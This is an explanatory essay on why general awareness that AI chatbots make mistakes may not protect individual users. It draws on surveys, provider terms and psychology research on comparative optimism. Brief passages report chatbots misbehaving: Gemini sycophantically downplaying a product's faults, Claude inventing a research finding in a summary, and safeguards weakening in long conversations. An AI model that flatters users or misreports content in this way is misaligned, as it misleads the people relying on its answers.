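# Why General Awareness of AI Unreliability May Not Protect Individual Users in the Moment

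## What is the claim that informed users carry the responsibility?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which its developer has trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next words. The answers are often right but sometimes badly wrong, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. General awareness means knowing that AI systems sometimes give wrong or harmful answers.

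A popular argument holds that because everybody has heard that chatbots make mistakes, anyone who acts on a mistaken answer took a known risk and should be held responsible for the result. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a review of the risks that chatbots pose to individual users, cites a survey in which 70% of users called ChatGPT helpful and 10% reported that following its guidance had caused them harm.

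### The claim at its strongest

There is good evidence for the claim's first premise, that users know AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check the output at least some of the time. One of them gave the reason "I am responsible for the results".

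Defenders can also argue that users are well placed to decide how much checking an answer deserves, because they know what it is for. A provider, meaning the company that offers an AI system to the public, rarely does. The same sentence about a medicine may help one user solve a crossword and another decide what dose to take. They can appeal to autonomy too, since adults buy shares and ride motorcycles knowing the risks, and most people would resent a rule that stopped them. If providers were held responsible for every error, they might refuse questions about medicine or law altogether, and careful users would lose a tool that serves them well.

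Several AI providers put a disclaimer, a notice that stays the same for every answer, under their chat windows. The blog post *AI Disclaimers* (2024) lists "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." and "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." Google had a similar line under Gemini, while Perplexity and Cohere had no explicit notice at the time.

The contracts go further. In its *Terms of Use* (2026), OpenAI requires users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, tells them not to treat it as "a sole source of truth", and puts any use of it at their "sole risk". It also caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or the user's last twelve months of payments. In its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy" and warns that detail can make a false answer look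 accurate. Its liability cap is similar but uses six months of payments. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of providers' terms, found that providers differ in how openly they acknowledge that AI makes mistakes and how tightly they restrict remedies.

Executives have given the same advice in public. NDTV reported in June 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said ChatGPT should be "the tech that you don't trust that much". Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recommended it as a "second opinion", according to the Free Press Journal. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, told the BBC in November 2025 that people should not "blindly trust" AI tools (*Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai*). In a November 2026 note on its Copilot assistant, Microsoft (2026) encouraged users to double-check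 facts before making decisions or acting.

Defenders of the claim can therefore point to years of genuine disclosure, but it is less consistent than the list suggests. Altman made that remark while observing that people have "a very high degree of trust" in ChatGPT, which is a reason to doubt that users have absorbed the warnings. Microsoft has also given users conflicting messages about Copilot. Its terms of October 2025 described the product as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice (Microsoft, 2025). ITPro traced similar wording back to 2023. After the line spread on social media, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion, Windows Central reported. Yet Microsoft's 2026 note presents Copilot as a tool for research, shopping, spreadsheets and email.

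The claim also concerns adults, but some users are children. OpenAI accepts users from age 13 with a parent's permission, while Anthropic requires users to be at least 18.

### What "unreliable" covers

The word "mistakes" in a disclaimer most naturally brings to mind hallucinations, false statements that an AI system presents as fact. OpenAI's help article *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists typical forms, including wrong dates and definitions, invented quotations, and citations of studies that do not exist. *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly*, also from OpenAI, adds that hallucinations are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are very specific, or when the answer depends on recent events. An answer that links to a source can still be wrong, because ChatGPT can misquote a real page or mix up details from several.

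Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy, is harder to see because a sycophantic answer may contain no checkable falsehood. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a paper on language models' disregard for truth, describes an example in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had the role of introducing a home automation device with connectivity problems. When the user remarked that these presumably weren't serious, Gemini called them "minor inconveniences" for most users, although nothing in the role description supported that. The role was partly a sales job, so the example mixes flattery with salesmanship, but the same pattern occurs in other settings, where a leading question gets the answer the user hoped for.

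Some unreliability also appears only as a conversation goes on. Providers build safeguards into chatbots, such as training a model to direct a person who mentions suicide to a crisis line. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a model that responds properly at first may respond badly many messages later. A user who has seen the safeguard work has some reason to expect it to work again.

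These kinds of failure matter for the claim because people can know about one and not another. "Can make mistakes" is a fair warning about invented citations, but it poorly describes a chatbot that agrees too readily or whose safeguards weaken over an evening of use.

Researchers describe the user's side of the problem in terms of reliance. Overreliance means following AI output that is wrong, underreliance means rejecting output that is right, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. If a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right, a user who accepts every answer overrelies ten times, and a user who rejects every answer underrelies 90 times. To do better than both, a user has to tell the wrong answers from the right ones, and an identical disclaimer under all 100 doesn't help with that. Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, a page of design guidance about the chatbot of that name, treats disclaimers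 as a way to reduce overreliance but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with real users.

### Four steps from awareness to protection

General awareness has to pass through four steps to protect someone from a particular error. In an invented example, a tenant receives an eviction notice and asks a chatbot how long there is to appeal. The chatbot says 30 days, but the true limit is 10.

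The tenant must first know that AI makes mistakes, and then believe that this applies to their own question, not just to careless people or silly questions. Someone who fails at the second step is making a self-exemption, which means accepting that a risk is real but judging oneself less exposed to it than other people.

Then the tenant must remember the risk at the moment of use, with the landlord's letter on the table and a clear, friendly answer on the screen. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more its users set aside their usual doubts about machines, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", according to McVerry's (2026) Penn State University article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

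Finally, the tenant must spot the error, or at least look up the rule, and act on the correct date. Wariness alone is not enough. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a paper and reading that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change and does not cover memory. Illingworth caught the invention only because the paper was Illingworth's own. Of the people who told Kelley and colleagues about their checking habits, 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, but an answer of "thirty days" does not look suspicious.

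The rates below are made up. Each is the share of people who pass a step among those who passed the one before it, so multiplying the rates gives the share who pass every step.

| Step | Invented pass rate | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that AI errs | 90% | 900 |
| Believes that this applies to oneself | 60% | 540 |
| Remembers it at the moment of use | 50% | 270 |
| Spots the error and acts | 50% | 135 |

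The product, 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, is 0.135, so 90% of people are aware but only 13.5% are protected. A survey that shows high awareness therefore can't by itself show that people are safe. Improving the lower rates would help more than raising awareness further. If a publicity campaign raised the first rate from 90% to 100%, protection would rise only to 15%. If a better tool for checking answers raised the last rate from 50% to 100%, protection would double to 27%.

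The model is crude, and it leaves out some things that favour the claim, most importantly avoidance. Some people know the risk and stay away from chatbots, or use them only for trivial tasks, so they never reach a moment when they need to remember it. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 37% of respondents did not use generative AI for personal or work tasks, and one explained, "My job relies on fact, therefore I have little use for AI." Awareness protects such a person completely, but it is less clear how many of them there are. The 37% includes people who had barely heard of the technology, and users and non-users expected mistakes at roughly similar rates, which suggests that awareness of error is not the main difference between them.

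People can also be protected without passing the four steps. If an employer requires staff to check everything, it hardly matters whether an employee feels at risk that day. A person who gets through all four steps on Monday can still miss an error on Tuesday. And the model doesn't include the harm of underreliance, so a user who rejected every answer would count as a success.

Multiplying the four rates is correct here because each applies only to people who passed every earlier step. A researcher who measured each rate separately in the whole population could not simply multiply them. The protected share could then be anywhere from zero, if the failures were spread as widely as possible, to 50%, if the same careful people passed every step.

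### Three senses of responsibility

"The user is responsible" can mean that the user caused the harm, must bear its consequences, or is the one who should prevent the next harm, and each of these can be true without the others.

The tenant missed the deadline both because the chatbot's answer was false and because the tenant did not check it. Showing that one of these contributed does not rule out the other. General awareness matters because a person who knew the risk and skipped an easy check clearly contributed to the outcome. How much they contributed depends on whether the check really was easy and on which of the four steps failed.

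Contracts and courts decide who must pay, and legal systems often deliberately separate that question from causation. Under workers' compensation, for instance, an employer typically covers an injured worker's losses without proof that the employer was at fault. Providers try to settle payment in advance with the phrases "sole risk" and "at your own risk" and with the $100 caps, and OpenAI has cited its terms in its defence in court. But a contract cannot settle the question alone. OpenAI limits its disclaimers to what the law permits and acknowledges that some countries and states do not allow them.

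To prevent future errors, the tenant can check the next answer, and the provider can change what every future tenant sees, for example by having the chatbot ask where the tenant lives or link to the court's own page. Members of the public seem to want both to act. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, and many called on users and the public, as well as government and industry, to address the risks. Kelley and colleagues, three of whom work for Google, wrote that they were "cautious of putting too much burden" on users.

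Most of the trouble with the claim comes from switching between these meanings. A disclaimer under the chat window is fair evidence that the tenant was warned, so it is relevant to how much the tenant is to blame. It may or may not determine who pays for the lost home. It is much weaker as a way to prevent such losses, because the next tenant will see the same disclaimer and will have to get through the same four steps.

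## How widely is AI unreliability known, and do people act on it?

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and found that 87% had heard at least a little about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 72% in August 2024. People can hear of chatbots without knowing that they make mistakes, but most of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed did know this.

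Awareness of chatbots falls with age. In the same Pew survey, 95% of adults under 30 had heard of them, compared with 70% of those aged 65 and over (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). An argument that relies on common knowledge is therefore weakest for older people, though only 23% of them use chatbots.

### People who stay away

Pew's February figures give a rough idea of how many people avoid chatbots because they doubt their accuracy. Pew found that 51% of adults did not use chatbots. Of these 2,502 non-users, 45% said that not trusting chatbots to give accurate information was a major reason, and another 30% called it a minor one. About 23% of all adults (45% of 51%) therefore avoid chatbots with distrust of their accuracy as a major reason.

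That probably overstates the effect of awareness. Non-users could name several reasons for not using chatbots, and 60% said a lack of interest was a major one, so many would stay away even if chatbots were always right. People who avoid chatbots can also still come across AI answers elsewhere. Sixty percent of adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and only 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% read AI answers without using chatbots.

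People who are wary of AI are also less likely to use it for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults, conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. The share was 21% among people who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 60% among those who felt more excited. Wariness may lead people to hold back, but the concern was about AI in general, which includes jobs and privacy. Some of the excited people may also have become so because a chatbot had helped them.

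### What users think of the answers

The claim about responsibility is mostly about people who use chatbots. Pollsters have studied these users' views most closely on health, where four recent American surveys asked them to judge what they got from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* reports on a survey of 5,111 adults from 20 to 26 October 2025. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* describes a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults from 27 October to 22 December 2025. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. The fourth is the June survey by Kikuchi and colleagues.

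| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | People who get health information from chatbots, even rarely | Accuracy of the information | 18% extremely or very accurate, 23% not too or not at all accurate |
| Raynes and Maese, October to December 2025 | People who used AI for health information in the past 30 days | Trust in its accuracy | 33% trust (4% strongly), 33% neither, 34% distrust |
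| KFF, February to March 2026 | People who used AI for physical health advice in the past year | Trust in AI tools to give reliable health information | 69% a great deal or a fair amount |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | 1,306 people who use chatbots for any of eight health purposes | Helpfulness of the information | 47% extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat, 5% not too or not at all |

Trust in AI looks twice as high in KFF's poll as in Gallup's, and much of the difference may come from the wording. KFF counted "a fair amount" as trust, while Gallup offered a neutral middle answer, which a third of users chose. People can therefore cite a survey to support either the claim that users trust AI or the claim that they don't.

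The two Pew results are compatible, although few users called the information highly accurate and nearly all called it helpful. A majority of the October users chose "somewhat accurate", and a person who finds nine in ten answers correct might reasonably choose that and still call the chatbot very helpful. Convenience also matters, and 48% of the October users rated chatbots highly convenient. On the whole, users seem to see chatbots as useful but fallible, as defenders of the claim say they do. They also sensibly rate chatbots below other sources for accuracy. Of those who get health information from doctors and other providers, 65% called it highly accurate, and 48% of those who use major health websites said the same of the websites.

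However, the heaviest users are the least wary. Among people who get health information from chatbots often or extremely often, 45% told Pew it was highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who do so sometimes or rarely. The frequent users are about 7 in 40 of the people who use chatbots for health. If each of them asked five times as many questions as other users (Pew did not measure this), the 18% of users who rate chatbots highly accurate would ask about 29% of the questions. Because a survey counts each person once, it can understate the share of questions that come from trusting users. The surveys don't show whether trust leads people to use chatbots more or use builds trust. If use builds trust, awareness may wear off in the people who most need it.

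### Do users check?

Someone who doubts an answer still has to find out whether it is wrong. In a second poll, of 2,480 adults between 7 and 31 May 2026, KFF (2026) asked how confident people were that they could tell true from false in health information from AI tools or chatbots. In total, 56% were confident, with 14% very confident and 42% somewhat confident. Confidence was higher among those who used AI for health information at least monthly (69%) than among those who used it occasionally or never (51%). In 2024, when KFF asked about information from chatbots in general, 56% of adults were not confident. The wording changed, so the apparent rise in confidence may not be real.

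Regular users may have earned some of their confidence through practice. However, Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), reporting on Pew's October survey, found that half of adults have at least some difficulty judging whether health information from any source is accurate. KFF did not test whether the confident people were right. In a separate poll, KFF found that people who use AI or social media for health information at least weekly are more likely than others to endorse false claims about vaccines. The false beliefs may well have come first or from somewhere else, but this correlation does not support the idea that regular use sharpens judgment.

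About three in ten of the monthly users did not feel able to tell true from false but still used AI for health information. They were aware of the problem, at least as it applied to their own judgment.

KFF's summary of the May poll suggests that confidence may be why few social media and AI users verify what they read. Among people who use social media for health information, 36% follow up with a doctor at least most of the time, 35% consult another online source and 21% check a government health agency's website. KFF put these questions only to that group, so the figures don't directly measure how often chatbot users verify answers.

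The nearest figure for AI comes from KFF's earlier poll. Of the people who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% for mental health advice. The groups were small (407 and 234 people), so the margins of error are 6 and 8 percentage points. Following up is also only a rough measure of checking. A patient may see a doctor about the same complaint without mentioning the chatbot, and someone who asked how much fibre is in lentils has no reason to see a doctor.

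Outside health, the largest survey is a study by Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey of Melbourne Business School, with the accounting firm KPMG, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. These results can be consistent with the survey by Kelley and colleagues, in which most people said they check at least some of the time, because someone who checks some answers and relies on others unchecked could be counted in both groups.

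All of these figures are self-reported, and people can report only the errors they noticed. Suppose two users each receive ten wrong answers, and one notices eight of them while the other notices none. The first will report many mistakes and low trust, while the second will report a helpful and accurate chatbot despite being in far more danger. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. That figure leaves out unsafe advice that users took to be safe, and it may include some good advice that sounded alarming.

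Self-reports of checking may be distorted in a different way, because checking sounds responsible and people may claim to do it more than they do. They may also mean different things by it, from calling a pharmacist to asking the same chatbot "are you sure?" And someone calmly telling a pollster that chatbots are unreliable is in a different situation from someone reading a fluent answer to an urgent question. To learn what people do in the second situation, researchers have to deliberately give them wrong answers and observe how they respond.

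### Why people use a source they doubt

In the West Health-Gallup survey, only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, but 14% had skipped a medical visit because of it. The question, printed in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, asked whether respondents had ever not gone to a healthcare provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what AI told them.

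Raynes and Maese take the two results to suggest that many people make health decisions on AI information without full confidence in it. The figures partly support this. If only 4% trust it strongly, then at least 10 of every 14 people who skipped a visit did not. But 33% trusted it at least somewhat, and all 14 could belong to that group, so the published figures don't show that anyone who distrusted AI skipped a visit on its advice. A skipped visit also isn't always a mistake, because some complaints get better by themselves, and 19% of the users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures.

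KFF's data on privacy are clearer on this point because they cover worry and behaviour in the same people. Of those who had entered personal medical information into an AI tool, 65% said they were concerned about its privacy, though only a quarter were very concerned. So people can sincerely worry about doing something and still do it. That doesn't make the act foolish, and people might have at least three innocent reasons for using a chatbot whose answers they doubt.

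The stakes are often low. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 59% of recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise, and a wrong calorie count rarely hurts anyone, so verifying every such answer would waste time. But 46% had asked about medication side effects and 44% had used AI to interpret medical information, where not checking is harder to justify.

Among the same recent users, 59% had used AI to research on their own before seeing a doctor, and 56% had done so afterwards. For these users, the doctor serves as a check on the AI. More worryingly, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 15% of all adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider at all. If the chatbot wrongly says that a symptom is harmless, the user may cancel the appointment at which someone would have caught the error.

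Others use AI because they can't afford or get access to care. In KFF's earlier poll, 19% of people who used AI for health said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same of having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Raynes and Maese report that 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. A fallible answer may be better than none, so using the chatbot can be a sensible choice for someone who fully understands the risk. But people who can't pay for a doctor are badly placed to follow the advice under the chat window, because they can't confirm the answer with one.

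Cost does not seem to be the only reason people use chatbots instead of doctors, since some do so in the United Kingdom, where seeing a general practitioner (GP) on the National Health Service (NHS) is free. The polling company Focaldata surveyed 2,093 UK adults online between 24 and 30 March 2026, according to Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice*. King's Health Partners (2026), which ran the study with Responsible AI UK and the Policy Institute at King's College London, reported that 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. Of those who had sought health advice from AI, 20% said it had not encouraged them to seek a professional opinion, and 21% had decided against seeking one. Their reasons for using AI included convenience (46%), curiosity (45%), doubt about whether the problem was serious enough for a GP (39%)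 and long waits for NHS services (25%), according to IET's *One in seven turning to AI chatbots for health advice*. The British 15% covers any past use and the American 14% covers only 30 days, so we cannot tell from these figures which country's patients more often use a chatbot in place of a doctor.

### Young adults and emotional support

Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that 20% of people under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, more than in any other age group. Four months later, in Pew's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam reported that 49% of adults under 30 say chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for support with loneliness, while 23% say they do more to help. These figures alone don't show that young people see the danger and exempt themselves from it.

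These figures don't establish that the people who think chatbots mostly hurt are also using them for emotional support, because the two groups may be different people. The 20% who use chatbots for emotional support could all be among the 51% who don't say chatbots mostly hurt, or even among the 23% who think they mostly help. They could also all be among the 49% who say chatbots mostly hurt. The figures come from two separate surveys, so they can't narrow down how much the groups overlap.

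The questions also differ. Emotional support or advice covers a quarrel with a flatmate or nerves before an interview. Companionship has more to do with loneliness, and only 7% of adults under 30 said they use chatbots for it. On support with stress, 32% of young adults said chatbots mostly hurt and 30% said they mostly help.

Even a person in both groups may not be making an exception of themselves. They might use a chatbot twice a year and worry about people who use it every night, or think it is bad for them too and keep going, as many smokers do. Surveys that compare users' views of their own case with the public's view of people in general have a similar weakness. Digital Health's *One in seven use AI chatbots instead of seeing a doctor* reported that in the UK study, 59% of those who had used AI for health advice said it had been good for their own physical health, while 36% of the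 public said chatbots are good for people's physical health. People who found a tool useless probably stopped using it. To detect self-exemption, researchers have to ask the same person about their own risk and the risk to others who use the chatbot in much the same way.

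## Why do people who know the risk think it applies to others?

When psychologists ask people to compare their own risks with other people's, they usually find comparative optimism, the tendency to rate one's own chance of a bad event below that of similar people. In the founding study, published in 1980, Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of 42 life events differed from their classmates'. Most thought themselves less likely to get divorced or develop a drinking problem, and more likely to own a home and live past 80. Weinstein's *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems* (1982) reported that another 100 students were significantly optimistic about 34 of 45 threats to health and life.

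Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) explain the usual method of measuring this bias in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*. Participants say, for example, how likely they are to get heart disease compared with the average student of their age and sex, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). A single answer of −2 doesn't show bias, because some students really are at lower risk. But everyone's risks must average out to the average risk, so a group whose answers average below zero appears to be biased.

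Third-person perception is the belief that a message or medium influences other people more than oneself. The idea comes from research on the mass media, and W. Phillips Davison described it in 1983 in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*. Researchers usually ask people how much a message influences them and how much it influences the public, then subtract the first rating from the second. Someone who rates the influence on themselves at 3 out of 7 and on the public at 5 has a gap of 2.

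The blog post *The Third Person Effect* retells one of Davison's examples, which comes from two American polls of 1945. Nearly four in five respondents said that the mass killings of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitudes toward Jews in the United States. In one of the polls, over half expected other people's attitudes to change. Davison wondered whether people overestimate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves.

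A chatbot user who knows the risk can still think they are less likely than other people to get a wrong answer, or less likely to be fooled by one.

### Why people make an exception of themselves

Weinstein's students were more optimistic about problems they thought they could control. This is partly sensible. As Harris and colleagues point out, the average risk of lung cancer includes both smokers and non-smokers, so a non-smoker has good reason to expect a lower risk. Chatbot users also control some things that matter, such as how clearly they ask and whether they check the answer. But they don't control the answer itself, so the tenant in the earlier example could have described the eviction notice perfectly and still been told 30 days.

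People may also compare themselves with a careless stereotype. A smoker may think of someone who smokes far more, and a chatbot user may think of someone who believes everything on a screen. Weinstein tested a related idea in a second experiment in 1980, in which students listed the factors they thought affected their own chances of various events, and other students read the lists. The readers became less optimistic but kept some of their optimism, which suggests that people partly forget that others take precautions too. The stereotype also depends on who is describing it. In interviews with 119 Russians about fake news in 2024, younger people typically thought older people were more at risk, while older people thought the same of the young.

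A third explanation is that people rely on base rates (figures for how often something happens) more when predicting other people's behaviour than when predicting their own. Researchers at New York University found this in a 2020 study of phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. They showed participants examples of such emails, along with figures for how many people had fallen for them, and tracked participants' eye movements to see when they read the figures.

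A disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't give an error rate, so users have to estimate it from the mistakes they have noticed. Those who have noticed none may be especially likely to think the risk applies to others, since Weinstein found that students were more optimistic about avoiding problems they had never had.

### What smokers know

The argument that informed chatbot users accept the risk closely parallels one in a long dispute about smoking. The economist W. Kip Viscusi analysed a 1985 survey in which more than 3,000 Americans estimated how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was about 43, and the average among smokers was about 37, while Viscusi put the true figure at between 5 and 10. Because smokers, if anything, overestimated the danger, Viscusi argued that they could not be said to smoke out of ignorance.

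The psychologist Paul Slovic replied that the question was about 100 smokers, not about the person answering it. Someone can believe that 37 in 100 smokers will get lung cancer without expecting to be one of the 37. Slovic also argued that young smokers misjudge how the risk builds up. Many expect to stop within a few years, before any harm is done, and don't foresee how hard quitting will be. They may know the risk of a lifetime of smoking and still think it has little to do with them.

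In a 2005 study by Weinstein and two colleagues, smokers in a national survey rated their own risk of lung cancer below the average smoker's and underestimated how much higher their risk was than a non-smoker's. Weinstein and colleagues concluded that smoking could not be treated as a fully informed choice.

Slovic and Weinstein were more convincing than Viscusi about what it means to know a risk, but Viscusi's numbers still matter. A smoker who thinks the average smoker's chance of lung cancer is 40%, and their own only 20%, is making an exception of themselves and still overestimating the danger. People who exempt themselves therefore don't always fear a risk too little. Whether they do depends on how high they think the risk is for others, and chatbots have no agreed risk figure like the one for lung cancer, because error rates vary with the model and the question.

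The parallel with smoking is also imperfect because the hazard of using a chatbot varies with the question, unlike the hazard of a cigarette, which is the same each time. A person can sensibly feel safe asking for a recipe and unsafe asking about a drug interaction.

### What surveys about AI have found

Most surveys find that people think AI is less of a problem for them than for others. *I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,004 people in the United States. Respondents tended to believe that they would benefit more than others from ChatGPT and were better able to use it critically, ethically and efficiently. In a 2024 survey of 974 people in Taiwan, Generation X, Millennials and Generation Z all thought the risks of AI affected other people more than themselves.

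Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* describes a survey in which researchers asked a representative sample in Poland about AI's risks to people at increasing social distance. Perceived risk was lowest for "you and your close ones" and rose for someone in the same city, then for a citizen, then for a person anywhere in the world. Women saw more risk overall than men, but the pattern hardly changed with age, education or professional status. The questions were about AI's negative consequences in general, and someone who worries little about being replaced by AI may still worry about its wrong answers.

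*The Third-Person Effect in Context of Generative AI's Effects and Regulations* describes a survey of ChatGPT users, who thought the chatbot did more harm to fellow users and to the wider society than to them personally. They can't have rated the effects on other users higher simply because they thought others use ChatGPT and they don't, but they may have thought others use it for riskier things.

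By contrast, *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (Fu and Li, 2026) found from 726 questionnaires that respondents recognised AI-generated misinformation could easily influence them too. This is evidence against the idea that people always exempt themselves. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, a study of attitudes to AI-generated misinformation in three countries, suggests how the findings can fit together, because participants admitted that they were susceptible but saw others as more vulnerable. Third-person perception measures only the difference, so a person can score 2 by rating their own susceptibility at 1 and the public's at 3, or their own at 5 and the public's at 7. The person who rates their own susceptibility at 5 has a much better reason to check than the one who rates it at 1.

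The gap may also shrink with experience. Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, analysed a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,100 employed Americans. About 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 40% expected one on themselves. Heavy users of AI were more likely to apply the general expectation to their own case. Among them, people who expected a major impact on workers were about 50 percentage points more likely than others to expect one on themselves, compared with about 40 points among light users, after adjustment for differences such as age and industry.

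ChatGPT was only weeks old at the time, so most of these people had become heavy users of other kinds of AI, and the question was about jobs. Ford also warns against calling the gap a bias, because nobody yet knows any worker's true risk. Experience appeared to have the opposite effect in Pew's survey on health information, where the most frequent chatbot users were the most likely to call the answers highly accurate. Using AI may convince people both that it is powerful enough to affect their jobs and that it is reliable enough to trust.

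### Does AI literacy help?

Teaching people more about AI may not stop them from thinking that its risks apply mainly to others. Several studies suggest that people who think they know a lot about AI are more inclined to do this. In the survey by Chung and colleagues, the gap between how well people thought they could use ChatGPT and how well they thought others could depended on how much they believed they knew about it, not on how much they actually knew.

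Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, ran two experiments in Taiwan with false health messages like those that circulate on the messaging app LINE. People wrote some of the messages and GPT-4 wrote the others. A typical one might claim that lemon water prevents 90% of cancers. In the first experiment, with 497 participants, people who rated their own AI literacy higher saw a larger gap between the messages' influence on others and on themselves (standardised coefficient 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 would be very strong). The gap was also larger among people who were more confident in their ability to verify information (0.24). It was smaller among people who found the messages hard to judge (−0.30), perhaps because the difficulty reminded them that they could be fooled too.

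Participants were right 53% of the time about whether a person or an AI had written a message, barely better than guessing. This suggests that many had overrated their skill with AI text. It doesn't show that they would have believed the lemon water claim, because a reader can be wrong about who wrote a message and still reject what it says.

The second experiment, with 378 people, was more encouraging. After a lesson of about 15 minutes, the gap shrank by 0.38 to 0.52 points, depending on whether the lesson covered how AI works, how to check facts or how messages manipulate emotions. The lesson on manipulation also improved people's ability to identify AI messages the most. Teaching therefore narrowed the gap, even though people who rated their own literacy higher tended to have a wider one. These results are compatible if some people who call themselves literate have had little practice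 at finding out when they are wrong. The narrower gap could also mean that participants became more confident in other people rather than less confident in themselves.

People also overestimate their results when they work with a chatbot. According to *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 Americans use ChatGPT on each of 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants scored about 13, roughly three points more than people who had taken the test without AI, but thought they had scored about 17. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. In a second study of 452 people, AI users still overestimated their scores when offered a bonus for estimating correctly.

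This is strong evidence that people who use AI miss its errors and don't realise how many they have missed. But participants judged their own scores without comparing them with other people's, so it isn't evidence that they think the risk applies only to others. Someone who overestimates their own score by four points could overestimate everyone else's by the same amount.

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults 18 short videos of ordinary scenes, half of them AI-generated, and asked which were which. Beforehand, participants predicted how many they would get right and where they would rank among 100 American adults. On average they predicted 62% correct and got 62%, but they placed themselves at about the 63rd percentile, nearly 13 points above their average percentile rank of 50 within the sample.

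On average, then, people expected to misjudge more than a third of the videos but still thought that most other people would do worse, as self-exemption predicts for people who know the risk. But some of the 13 points may be justified, because participants compared themselves with all American adults, while Xue and colleagues ranked them only against one another. People who take part in online studies may be better than average at spotting AI video, even though the sample roughly matched the population in age, gender and race.

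Participants who reported higher AI literacy did better on the task but overrated themselves by more. The link between literacy and overrating was partly built into the questions, because the literacy scale consisted of three questions about detecting AI content. People who said they were good at spotting AI videos also predicted they would do well at it. These results support teaching people to test their skill, but they don't show that learning about AI makes people worse judges of themselves.

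### The statistical objection

All this research depends on being able to tell a biased group from one whose members are right about their risk. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011), Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that the usual method can't do so. Suppose that a disease will strike 5 people in 100 and that all 100 know their fate. The 95 who will stay healthy rightly say that their risk is below average, and each answers −1. The 5 who will fall ill answer +3, the highest number available. The sum is 5 × 3 − 95 × 1 = −80, so the average is −0.8. A researcher would report comparative optimism, although nobody is mistaken. For the average to be zero, each of the 5 would have to answer +19.

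Nobody knows their fate so exactly, but Harris and colleagues explain that a weaker form of the problem remains when people know something relevant to their own risk, such as a family history of the disease. They also describe two problems that don't depend on the scale. A random sample is more likely to include too few of the unlucky minority than too many. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are, because there is more room to guess too high than too low.

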